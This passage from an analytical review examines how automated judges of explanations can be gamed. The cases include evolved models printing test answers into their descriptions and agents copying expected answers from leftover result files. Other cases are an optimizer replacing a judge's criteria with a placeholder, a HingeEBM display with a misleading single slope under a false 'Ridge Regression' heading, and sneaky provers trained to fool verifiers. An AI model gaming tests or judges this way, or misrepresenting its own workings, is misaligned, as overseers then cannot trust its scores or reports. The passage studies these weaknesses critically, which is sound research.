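|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | which inputs matter, and in which direction | 6 | 26 |
| Point simulation | the output for a given input | 17 | 26 |
| Sensitivity analysis | how the output changes when an input changes | 6 | 26 |
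| Counterfactual reasoning | which input value gives a target output | 2 | 26 |
| Structural understanding | for example, whether ten operations are enough to compute the output | 2 | 26 |
| Complex function simulation | the output when the data contain thresholds, curves or interactions | 10 | 27 |

The paper calls the split random, but a random split would almost never put such equal numbers of questions from all six categories in the held-out set. Point simulation makes up 40% of the development questions but only 17% of the held-out ones. A model's score can therefore differ between the two sets just because the mix of questions differs.

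The main experiments were nine runs. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each ran at three levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Code ran three more times with slightly different prompts. Together the runs produced 467 working models, which Singh and colleagues compared with 16 existing methods.

### Gains on new questions and in data analysis

The existing methods showed a clear trade-off between predictive accuracy and readability for GPT-4o. Average prediction ranks were scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, ranked 0.16, but GPT-4o answered only 17% of the held-out questions about it correctly. For ordinary linear regression, it answered 69% correctly, and the most readable methods ranked between 0.60 and 0.82. Several evolved models did well on both measures. HingeEBM ranked 0.19 and scored 71%, and TeacherStudentRuleSpline ranked 0.36 and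 scored 80%.

These results come from the held-out questions, so reciting development answers can't explain them. The best scores are probably slightly too high, though, because they were picked as the highest of 467 noisy scores. HingeEBM's lead over linear regression is also only about three questions in 157, so it mostly improved prediction at about the same readability. The researchers also tested the models from one run for prediction on 16 new data sets and for readability on the held-out questions. SmartAdditive, an evolved model, remained competitive on prediction and scored 69% for readability, compared with 49% for the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an existing method that mainly adds up one curve per input.

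Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the evolved models to other AI agents as data analysis tools and tested the agents on the BLADE benchmark. *BLADE* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 12 data sets, each with a research question and expert analyses for comparison. Singh and colleagues used 13 data sets and their own marking scheme, in which GPT-4o compared each analysis with the experts' and marked its correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10. Each agent analysed each data set three times, and GPT-4o marked each analysis three times.

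| Agent | Standard tools | With the evolved models | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

The gain of "up to 73%" is a percentage of the starting mark, so it depends on where the scale begins. If marks are counted from 1, the lowest possible, the same improvement is 94%. According to the paper's text, every agent improved on all 13 data sets, but its table shows one small decline, from 7.9 to 7.7, for Copilot with Sonnet on a data set about schools.

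Singh and colleagues also checked whether the agents did better just because the prompt pointed them to a particular package. Pointing them to one of two existing packages instead changed the average mark by between −2.4% and +3.4%, so the content of the new package mattered. But GPT-4o was again the judge, and the models' descriptions had evolved to suit GPT-4o as a reader. The agents' reports could have inherited a style that GPT-4o follows easily. Given the expert analyses, this is less of a worry for correctness than for clarity.

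### Answers printed in the description

The agent could read the development questions but was instructed not to write out the answers in place of building a model. Some of the evolved models printed the answers anyway. These models scored high on the development questions but much lower on the held-out ones, most noticeably in the Codex run with the highest reasoning effort. Singh and colleagues inspected the suspicious models by hand and found that the descriptions often contained answers to the development questions.

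Such a description can be entirely accurate. Suppose a complicated model correctly prints the line "prediction at x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0: 5.97". The line gets full marks on the question about that point, but a reader who wants the prediction for x₀ = 3 learns almost nothing from it. Simulatability concerns inputs in general, but the development score only covered the inputs in the questions.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a more direct version from a system for contract analysis. Early test runs left old result files in a folder that the agents could open. The agents found the expected answers there, copied them word for word and passed all 47 cases. Without access to files, the same system passed 68.1%. Across six sets of cases, runs with access to the answers always scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

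Singh and colleagues report that most of the evolved regression models did carry over to new questions, with a correlation of r = 0.65 between development and held-out scores. This correlation covers 228 models from four runs, after excluding the region of the plot where held-out scores fell far below development scores. Excluding models because their two scores disagree is bound to raise the correlation. Suppose three models score 50%, 60% and 70% on both sets, and a fourth, which outputs prewritten answers, scores 95% on the development set and 40% on the held-out set. The correlation across all four is −0.43, and without the fourth it is exactly 1. The reported 0.65 therefore describes only the models that remained after the exclusion, and can't show how far to trust a development score before the held-out score is known. Even among the remaining models, one score accounts for about 42%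 of the variation in the other.

Questions on the same topic could differ greatly in difficulty, so a lower held-out score also doesn't prove recitation. Pooled over all models, GPT-4o passed a development question about which inputs had a negligible effect 87% of the time, but passed three held-out questions asking for the one input with no effect only 7% of the time. Held-out scores were sometimes higher, as when the pass rate was 24% on a development question with twelve active inputs and 90% on three held-out questions with seven to nine. The evidence for recitation is that the researchers read the descriptions and found the answers in them.

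### One slope on display, another model underneath

A subtler gap arises when the printed description and the predictor are different objects. Singh and colleagues closely examined ten evolved models, and eight of them pair a standard predictor with a display that the agent optimized separately. HingeEBM first fits a sum of straight pieces, so the slope for each input can change at certain values. If this leaves enough of the variation unexplained, it fits an EBM to what is left over and predicts the sum of the two. The description omits the EBM and gives each input a single slope, even where the first fit has several.

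Singh and colleagues fitted HingeEBM to 300 artificial cases with four inputs. The effect of one input, x₂, had a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above zero. The printed description was a single equation that gave x₂ a slope of 1.54. The paper describes this as approximating the average effect, but an average of 0.3 and 1.5 can't exceed 1.5. The number is very close to the slope above zero, as one would expect from the display code, which turns a piece such as a × max(0, x − t) into the slope a everywhere, although the piece is flat below t. Raising x₂ from −1 to 0 adds 1.54 to the output in the printed equation, but 0.3 in the formula that generated the data.

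The description also carried the heading "Ridge Regression", with a regularization setting supposedly chosen by cross-validation, although HingeEBM is not ridge regression. SmartAdditive prints the same heading above the output of a different method. The headings may help because a language model that has seen many ridge regressions will assume the equation below is the complete model. The tests don't penalize a false heading, because none of the six kinds of question is about how the model was fitted.

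A simpler function shows how wrong a single slope can be without a test detecting it. Let f(x) = 2 max(0, x), which is zero for negative x and 2x for positive x. For example, x could be income relative to a tax-free allowance, and f the tax. If x is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, its variance and its covariance with f are both 1/3, so the best-fitting line has slope 1. The mean of f is 0.5, so the line is x + 0.5. The line's variance is 1/3 and the variance of f is 5/12, so R², the share of the variance of f that the line explains, is (1/3)/(5/12) = 0.8.

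| Question | Answer from the line x + 0.5 | Correct answer for f |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Change when x rises from −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Change when x rises from −1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change when x rises from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest x with an output of 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the test had only the first three questions, the line would get full marks. An agent that can see the questions can get this result deliberately, by choosing a line through any two test points. The other four questions all expose the error. For someone well below the allowance, the line gives a negative tax and implies that earning more raises the bill, when in fact the bill stays the same.

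Where the inputs lie partly determines whether a single slope is a fair summary. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that the best line through a curved function changes with the distribution of the inputs. For the tax function, the best line has slope 2 if all incomes are above the allowance and slope 0 if all are below it. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) therefore argue that such a slope needs a new interpretation when the true function isn't linear, and propose one based on slopes between pairs of cases. With one input, the fitted slope is the average of the slopes between all pairs, with more weight on pairs that are further apart. In the tax example, the slope is 0 for two people below the allowance, 2 for two people above it, and something in between for a mixed pair. The weighted average is 1, which correctly describes the population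 as a whole but not any individual who stays on one side of the allowance.

A display can guard against this by printing a single slope only when the line fits well. SmartAdditive prints one if R² on the training data exceeds 0.90 and the input matters enough. Otherwise, it prints a table of the values piece by piece. On the artificial data from the HingeEBM example, it printed a table for x₂, which shows the bend. A later version lowered the threshold to 0.70, so the tax function, with its R² of 0.8, would appear as a single slope instead of a table.

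Even the stricter rule can let through a slope that is wrong for many people. Suppose x is uniform between −0.25 and 1, so that a fifth of the people are below the allowance. The best line has a slope of about 1.79 and an R² of 0.98, well above the threshold, but the true slope for the fifth below the allowance is still 0. The errors in the predicted tax are fairly small within this range, but outside it, at x = −1, the line gives about −1.66 instead of 0.

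A one-slope display helps a reader who wants to know which inputs matter most, and in which direction, over the range of the data. On a BLADE data set about mortgage lending, HingeEBM's printed coefficients helped the agents notice a small effect of gender, and the average mark for Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. But the same display misleads a reader who asks about one person, about a threshold, or about what to change to get a different outcome. An honest version would be labeled as an approximation and include its range and R². HingeEBM's would also have to mention the second stage, which is present only when the first stage leaves a noticeable part of the variation unexplained.

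The evaluation in the loop gave the agent little reason to print such a warning. It measured prediction on the 65 public data sets, where the hidden stage could help, but its questions were about models fitted to artificial data, often generated from simple formulas. A description could be nearly exact for those models and poor for a model of real house prices without changing either score. For some questions, the reference answer came from the formula behind the data rather than from the fitted model, so a good description of the data would earn full marks regardless of what the model predicted.

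### Replacing GPT-4o with another evaluator

Singh and colleagues repeated the questions with two other language models to check whether the scores depended on GPT-4o. They tested 41 existing and evolved models from one run. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.83 with those from GPT-5.4 and at 0.85 with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a slightly reworded prompt. With both judges, the evolved models still offered better combinations of prediction and readability than the existing ones.

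The scores were less stable across judges than the ranking. GPT-5.4 was stricter overall than GPT-4o. Under GPT-5.4, the scores of EBM and TabPFN fell to about zero, and that of a standard boosted-tree model fell from 53% to 15%. One reason was that GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed, and its occasional correct guesses raised the scores. Haiku was more lenient than GPT-4o.

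The choice of judge also affected what the search produced. In a separate run with GPT-5.4 as the judge inside the loop, the agent favoured penalized linear models, small trees and programs that choose a method for each data set, whereas the runs with GPT-4o tended towards sums of hinges and stumps. The best models from the GPT-5.4 run scored 71% to 73% on the held-out questions, slightly above the 69% for linear regression.

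Agreement between language models can't show that a description matches its predictor, because all the models read the same printed answer or misleading slope. It also can't show that people would understand the description. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their tests measure readability for people, and leave the question to future user studies.

### Correct answers that don't depend on the explanation

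GPT-4o's lucky guesses are a mild form of a wider problem with judges that answer questions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using text classifiers, such as ones that sort biographies by profession. A language model, the simulator, predicted which class the classifier would choose for a new text. In some conditions the simulator had first seen explanations of the classifier, and in others only the names of the classes.

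The researchers picked the test texts so that the sorting model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A simulator that ignored the sorting model and always gave the true class would therefore score 0.5. Given only the class names, the simulator Qwen-3.5-9B scored above 0.7 on several data sets, which requires it to match at least 40% of the sorting model's mistakes, possibly because some texts mislead both models. A score that the simulator reaches without an explanation can't be credited to the explanation.

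Adding explanations brought small gains with three of the four simulators, but the pattern reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were clearest on data about emotions with easily confused labels, where a simulator has more trouble finding the answer on its own. In one comparison, on telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another used words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", which it counted as evidence against the class. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712. Poché and colleagues note that their results don't prove that the simulators never use explanations. Hiding the class names did not solve the problem, because explanations that gave the names away then scored highest.

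The questions in *Agentic-imodels* are better protected here because nobody can know from general knowledge what a model fitted to artificial data predicts for x₀ = 2. A high score therefore requires information from the description. A test that demands predictions also seems harder to pass with good style alone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) had a language model rewrite explanations of question-answering systems more fluently, and found that fluency alone did not help a judge predict the systems' answers and that the information in the explanation mattered more.

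### Rationales written in the judge's vocabulary

A judge that grades a rationale without having to use it is more easily swayed by wording. Language-model judges can reward text that adds nothing of substance, and *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) cites several earlier findings of this weakness. In the production case, the share of passing rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision, which shows how an optimizer can find this weakness without being told to look for it.

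Wahi describes a system that looked for clauses that break a company's rules. One language model repeatedly rewrote the system's prompt to improve its scores, while another compared each rationale with a reference written by a human reviewer. The comparison gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and the rewritten prompt made every rationale begin with a fixed passage full of them.

The original 23.1% was probably not a fair measure of the rationales either. In one example, the system and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The system's reason was that the contractor didn't control the result, and the reviewer's was that this was the wrong type of contract. Wahi considers both reasons valid, yet the judge failed the system's version because a standard phrase was missing. Some of the rationales that passed after the change may therefore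 have deserved to pass before it. The judge's reliance on standard phrases made the score too low for some rationales at first and too easy to raise afterwards.

Most of Wahi's sets of cases were also small, with fewer than 20 entries. In a set of that size, 23.1% must be three out of 13, and no share of 13 comes to 80.0%, so the two percentages refer to different numbers of rationales unless they combine several sets. Wahi is the sole author, each pass rate comes from a single run, and the systems are not public, so nobody else can check the details.

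The same report shows that a judge can fit too closely to the cases used to tune it. The judge rated software quality on a five-point scale, and an optimizer rewrote its instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of senior engineers. Its ratings exactly matched the engineers' on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the 15, the judge matched the engineers on 12 of the 15 and 28 of the 54, which leaves 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%.

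Some of the drop may come from errors in the labels rather than from less agreement with people. Engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories. The labels for the other 39 came from a language model that Wahi had tuned until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Still, a developer who had seen only the 80% would have trusted the judge far too much.

Over four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the ratings for serious defects and asked for explicit checks, but agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Wahi then left the criteria unchanged but had the judge give its reasons before its rating instead of after it, which raised agreement to 51.9%.

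In an early prototype of this tuning process, the optimizer replaced the criteria with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every quality. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the placeholder version as the best. A person discovered the mistake during a manual check.

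## Training solutions to convince a small checker

When developers find a flaw in a judge, they can collect examples that exploit it and train the judge on them. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method from OpenAI based on this idea. One language model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains against it. Between rounds, the researchers retrain the verifier on new solutions, including ones it wrongly scored highly.

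This judge scores solutions on correctness, not simplicity. The experiment therefore tests checkability, which is close to legibility, and applies only indirectly to judges that count words or rules. But it does show whether people benefit when a model optimizes its text for an automated judge, which the studies of formulas and printed equations left open.

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness requires the helpful prover's solutions to be correct and the verifier to accept them all. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Together, the conditions rule out a verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything. They prove that both conditions hold exactly at the equilibria of an idealized game in which the verifier moves first and the prover gives its best response. The proof allows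 the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, and training real networks isn't guaranteed to find such an equilibrium, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

### One round of training

Every problem has a known numerical answer, and a program labels a solution correct if its final answer matches. Kirchner and colleagues added about 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set and gave half of the training problems to the prover and half to the verifier. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family and had some prior training on maths, including human-written derivations. In the main runs, the verifier's pretraining took about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's.

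In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on solutions sampled from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. The verifier learns to give each solution z a score V(z), which can be any number, so that correct solutions score higher than incorrect ones to the same problem. If a correct solution scores 1.5 and an incorrect one 0.5, the scores imply a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, that the first is better, and training raises this probability.

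The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that score highly, and in the sneaky role, incorrect solutions that score highly. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch, and let a be +1 if the solution's correctness fits the role and −1 if it doesn't. The reward that worked best is

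R = a × V′ if V′ is above 0, and R = −1 otherwise.

A second version gives a reward of V, the plain score, if the solution's correctness matches the role, and −2 if it doesn't. A third always gives V, regardless of role or label. The table shows all three rewards for an invented batch of four solutions whose scores average zero, so that V′ = V.

| Solution | Score V | Best reward, helpful | Best reward, sneaky | Second version, helpful | Score alone |
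|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

The best-performing reward penalizes the helpful prover more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but fairly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this to put convincingness first. The second version of the reward puts correctness first, as their theory recommends, but training with it worked less well. They think this is because the helpful and sneaky roles soon adopted different styles, so a verifier could separate correct from incorrect solutions by style without learning to find mistakes. Under the second version, a very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training. Under the best-performing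 reward, it could do so in the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

A round in the main run ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The next round restarts both models from their initial weights, and the only change is that the verifier's training data now include the latest solutions.

### How exploits changed with rounds and verifier size

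The sneaky prover succeeded in round after round, but it needed more and more training steps. Because the two roles share one set of weights, the delay might have come from the helpful role's training rather than a better verifier. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained sneaky provers that did not share weights with a helpful one. They trained these provers against verifiers of several sizes, using each of the three rewards. With the first two rewards, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the solutions were wrong and scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the score alone, it counted as successful when accuracy fell below 0.2.

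These attacks also took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Two of the three attacks kept working until round 4, counting from round 0, against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Kirchner and colleagues caution that their attacks are far from complete, so even the larger verifier may have exploits that a longer or different search would find.

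The kind of exploit also changed. OpenAI's summary page, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives two sneaky solutions to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculates Shawna's age as 9 but then claims that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is now right but the setup is wrong, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake. When GPT-4 rated short portions of sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. This suggests that the flaws became more isolated but a strong model could still detect them.

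Training worked much the same way for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers and barely readable solutions. One sample solution to the problem about Shawna's father, who is 45, repeats phrases about "useful concepts" and "useful notations" and gives the answer as 385 dollars. A verifier that small may be unable to check the mathematics, in which case training would not reward the prover for writing it clearly.

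More surprisingly, a verifier of the prover's own size also worked badly. The provers became accurate, but their solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although they can't rule out badly tuned settings in either case. If they are right, the strongest available model would not be the safest judge when the writer is an equally strong model of the same family.

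### Rewarding the score alone

Kirchner and colleagues also ran series of rounds in which the verifier's score was the prover's only reward. They call this "iterative Goodharting" because it resembles ordinary training against a learned reward model. The prover has no assigned role, and a correct answer increases its reward only if it increases the verifier's score. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy, averaged over the last 80 steps, fell below 0.2. This drop in accuracy during training for a high score is the overoptimization pattern that Gao and colleagues measured.

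After each round, the researchers updated the verifier by adding equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from all stages of the prover's training to its data. In later rounds, the collapse generally took longer to appear, although for one verifier size it came earlier again at some point. Verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size benefited most, and the largest of these soon withstood 8,000 steps without a collapse. This robustness was partly specific to the attack, since the same verifiers' resistance to attacks using either of the other two rewards improved in some cases but not all.

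So in this version, labels affect the prover only through the verifier. With the better reward, the program that checks final answers also affects the prover's reward directly, so a wrong solution can never earn a positive reward in the helpful role, however high its score. A developer who optimizes explanations for a simplicity score usually has no such program, because nobody has a list of explanations that people are known to understand.

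### Tests with people under a time limit

For the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. For each one, they had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a problem was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. One solution in the instructions adds six numbers, the weights of five animals and a container, and every step is hard to check in that time. The researchers showed the solutions in random order, balanced correct and incorrect ones, and limited each contractor to four hours. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

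The first comparison used a prover trained only to get the right answer, with no verifier. Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. The contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the initial model. According to OpenAI's summary, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where readers most need to be able to check the solution.

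Some of these errors may not have been real. The program's labels depend on the final answer, but the contractors were told to judge the whole solution. If the researchers scored the contractors against the program's labels, anyone who rejected a garbled derivation with a correct final answer was counted as wrong. This would exaggerate the loss of accuracy but would not explain why the contractors also became slower.

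Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the last round, they judged them about as well as those of the initial model, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The training thus preserved legibility while accuracy rose, but did not make solutions easier to check than they had been at the start. The result applies only to problems of middling difficulty for the prover, because the researchers left out about a third of the problems, on which all 128 sampled solutions were correct or all were incorrect.

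The other human results come from an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. They became less accurate on sneaky solutions from later rounds, but this may have been because the flaws were subtler or because the contractors were tired. With score-only training, their accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, though fatigue could have hidden an improvement or practice a decline. The solutions also came from the end of each round, after the prover's accuracy had collapsed, so the pilot doesn't show how legible they were when the prover was at its best. The pilot gives no evidence that score-only training helps people, but it is too weak to rule that out.

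Optimizing text for a small model's judgement can therefore help people, at least in grade-school maths, when a program supplies correctness labels and the developers retrain the judge between rounds. The study does not show this for a judge that is never updated. The closest case is the first round, when the verifier had been trained only on the initial prover's solutions. People found the helpful prover's solutions from that round harder to judge than those from later rounds. Every round starts from the same weights, so the improvement must come from the verifier's additional data or from the longer training that a more robust verifier allowed.

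### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the method kept half of the accuracy gain from correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only prover. Together, these reports would mean that the initial model solved about 40%.

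Training for legibility may reduce accuracy by less than this experiment measured. The model had to use the same text to find the answer and present it to a reader, and a model that could work in private first might lose less accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, if they had known a principled way to choose the stopping point. A fair measure would compare the two methods at equal accuracy or at equal legibility.

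Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Correctness* that the effect on accuracy depends on the model being trained. They cut off that model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a smaller model finish it. The trained model earned 1 point if the smaller model then reached the correct answer and 0.1 if its own answer was correct, plus a reward for proper formatting. On a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77.0% accuracy with this training and 76.2% with correctness-only training. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 45.0% with this training and 50.0% with correctness-only training.

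The smaller model in that study never changed, so it was strictly a fixed judge. But misleading it did not increase the writer's reward, which depended on whether the smaller model's answer was correct. The obvious loophole is to state the answer early in the reasoning, so that the smaller model only has to copy it. Lee and colleagues also report that when the writer was trained only for correctness, the smaller model became worse at finishing the writer's reasoning late in training, even though the writer's accuracy remained stable. This resembles the drop in legibility to humans that Kirchner and colleagues saw, but nobody tested these texts on people.

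Models already trained for accuracy show a weaker version of the same tension. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models partial reasoning from 12 openly available models and measured how often they could complete it correctly. A model's accuracy correlated at −0.39 with the usefulness of its reasoning to the weak models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was among the four most accurate. The rank correlation between overall accuracy and usefulness was only about −0.17, so an accurate model is not necessarily hard to follow.

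Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether complete solutions were correct. On competition maths, the weak models raised fewer false alarms about solutions from models whose reasoning was more useful. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because a weak model can recheck a calculation but can't supply scientific facts it doesn't know. The success with grade-school maths may not extend to subjects where readers can't verify the steps themselves.

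### A separate model to rewrite the answer

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the working for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one. As in the original game, the verifier trains on labelled solutions from both roles and stays fixed while the translator trains.

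The solver and translator were both versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. The researchers ran eight rounds of training on 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translator. On 1,024 test problems, the base model solved 9.6% and the trained solver 57.0%. The translator answered 56.9% correctly, and its answers matched the solver's in 99.8% of cases. A single prover trained by roughly the original method solved only 22.3%.

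The 99.8% is less impressive than it looks, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The comparison with 22.3% also overstates the benefit of dividing the work. That prover kept only about 27% of the gain from correctness training, compared with half at OpenAI. It also had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have been another main cause of the loss.

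When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the translator still has to present the wrong answer. It receives −2 if it changes the answer or if its text scores below the average of its batch. Otherwise, the reward is the normalized score when the solver was right and minus that score when the solver was wrong. The negative reward is meant to discourage convincing arguments for wrong answers, but unconvincing ones are penalized more, because each batch contains four texts and a normalized score therefore can't exceed about 1.73. The verifier can in principle learn to reject convincing arguments for wrong answers, but the reward does little to encourage the translator to make the mistake easy to see.

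Kim and Lee did not test the rewrites on people. They observe that the translator's text generally became shorter and more structured, but their example suggests that this can make checking harder. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. Before training, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it showed only the multiplication and gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translator from the same round also stopped at 126, but gave 126 as the answer. The two texts show essentially the same working, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right. This is one example, but scoring by word count would rank the shorter text above the original.

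A rewrite can be checkable without reporting how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer, which is a much weaker condition than faithfulness in the usual sense. The prompt does ask for the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't enforce it, and the verifier is given only the problem and the rewrite. Suppose the solver calculated 4 × 42 because the total must be four times yesterday's number. A rewrite that added 42 and 126 could earn the full reward, and so could one that replaced a lucky guess with a sound derivation. In the original game, the text comes before the answer and can influence it, although it may still be a convincing but false account of how the solver reached the answer. A rewrite is produced after the solver has finished. It can help someone decide whether 168 is correct, but predicting whether the solver will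 get the next problem right requires knowing how it solved this one.

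## Simple explanations that give the wrong reasons

A judge that reads only text can't check whether an explanation truthfully reports how the model reached its answer. The argument runs as follows.

1. The judge's score depends only on the question, the answer and the explanation.
2. Two models can give the same answer and the same explanation for different internal reasons, so the explanation can be faithful for one model and unfaithful for the other.
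3. The judge then gives both models the same score, apart from random variation in its marking.
4. The score therefore can't reward an explanation for being faithful.

Suppose trains on two lines leave a station together. One line runs every 16 minutes and the other every 17, and two models are asked when trains on both lines will next leave together. One model works out that the lowest common multiple of 16 and 17 is 272. The other finds 272 in an answer key in its prompt and then writes out the same calculation. Both responses are correct and clear, and even a judge that never misreads anything would have to give them the same mark.

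Models do arrive at the same behaviour for different reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

Scores can still be related to faithfulness, because an explanation that contradicts its own answer is probably unfaithful and a judge can mark it down for that. The argument applies only to judges that can't intervene. A judge that could remove the answer key and ask again would often see the second model's answer change.

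### Whether honest reports are easier to learn

If honest and dishonest explanations earn the same score, which kind a model learns depends on something other than the score. Honest explanations might be easier to learn because the real cause is already present in the model, while a false account has to come from somewhere else. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model to report its actual reasons and another to report equally plausible false ones, then compare how many examples each copy needs. They could also check whether honest reports become more common during training against a judge that scores both kinds equally.

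Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained language models to describe features, patterns in a model's internal activity that respond to particular inputs, such as city names. With 1,024 examples per layer (0.8% of the available features), Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its eventual score at describing its own features. Qwen3-8B, trained to describe the same Llama features, reached only 35% of its eventual score.

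So a model seems to have an advantage in learning facts about itself. But both models were trained on labels that rewarded true descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show that a model would learn honest reports if false ones scored just as well. Honest reporting wasn't the default either. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, before any such training, whether removing a hint from a question would change its answer. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although they had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers did change.

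If the judge scores a true and a false explanation equally, ease of learning could determine which one the model gives. But if the judge prefers the false one even slightly, optimization pushes the model away from honesty.

### What a preference for simplicity leaves out

A simplicity score often creates such a preference, because describing exceptions and interactions takes more words. Suppose a model has six inputs and an explanation uses 60 words, ten on the effect of each input. If the effect of each input also depends on every other input, describing the 15 pairs at ten words each takes another 150. A judge that counts words gives the 60-word version a better score, however many of the model's decisions depend on the interactions. In the lender example, a fidelity term limited this kind of omission to clauses that affected few applicants, but a judge that scores only the text imposes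 no such limit.

Admitting an embarrassing cause alongside a respectable derivation makes an explanation longer, so a judge that rewards brevity favours leaving the cause out. When the admission replaces the derivation, the judge can favour honesty. "I copied 272 from the answer key" is seven words long, shorter than most derivations, and would score better on a word count. The judge rewards whichever account is shorter, and for a complicated model the shorter account is rarely the true one.

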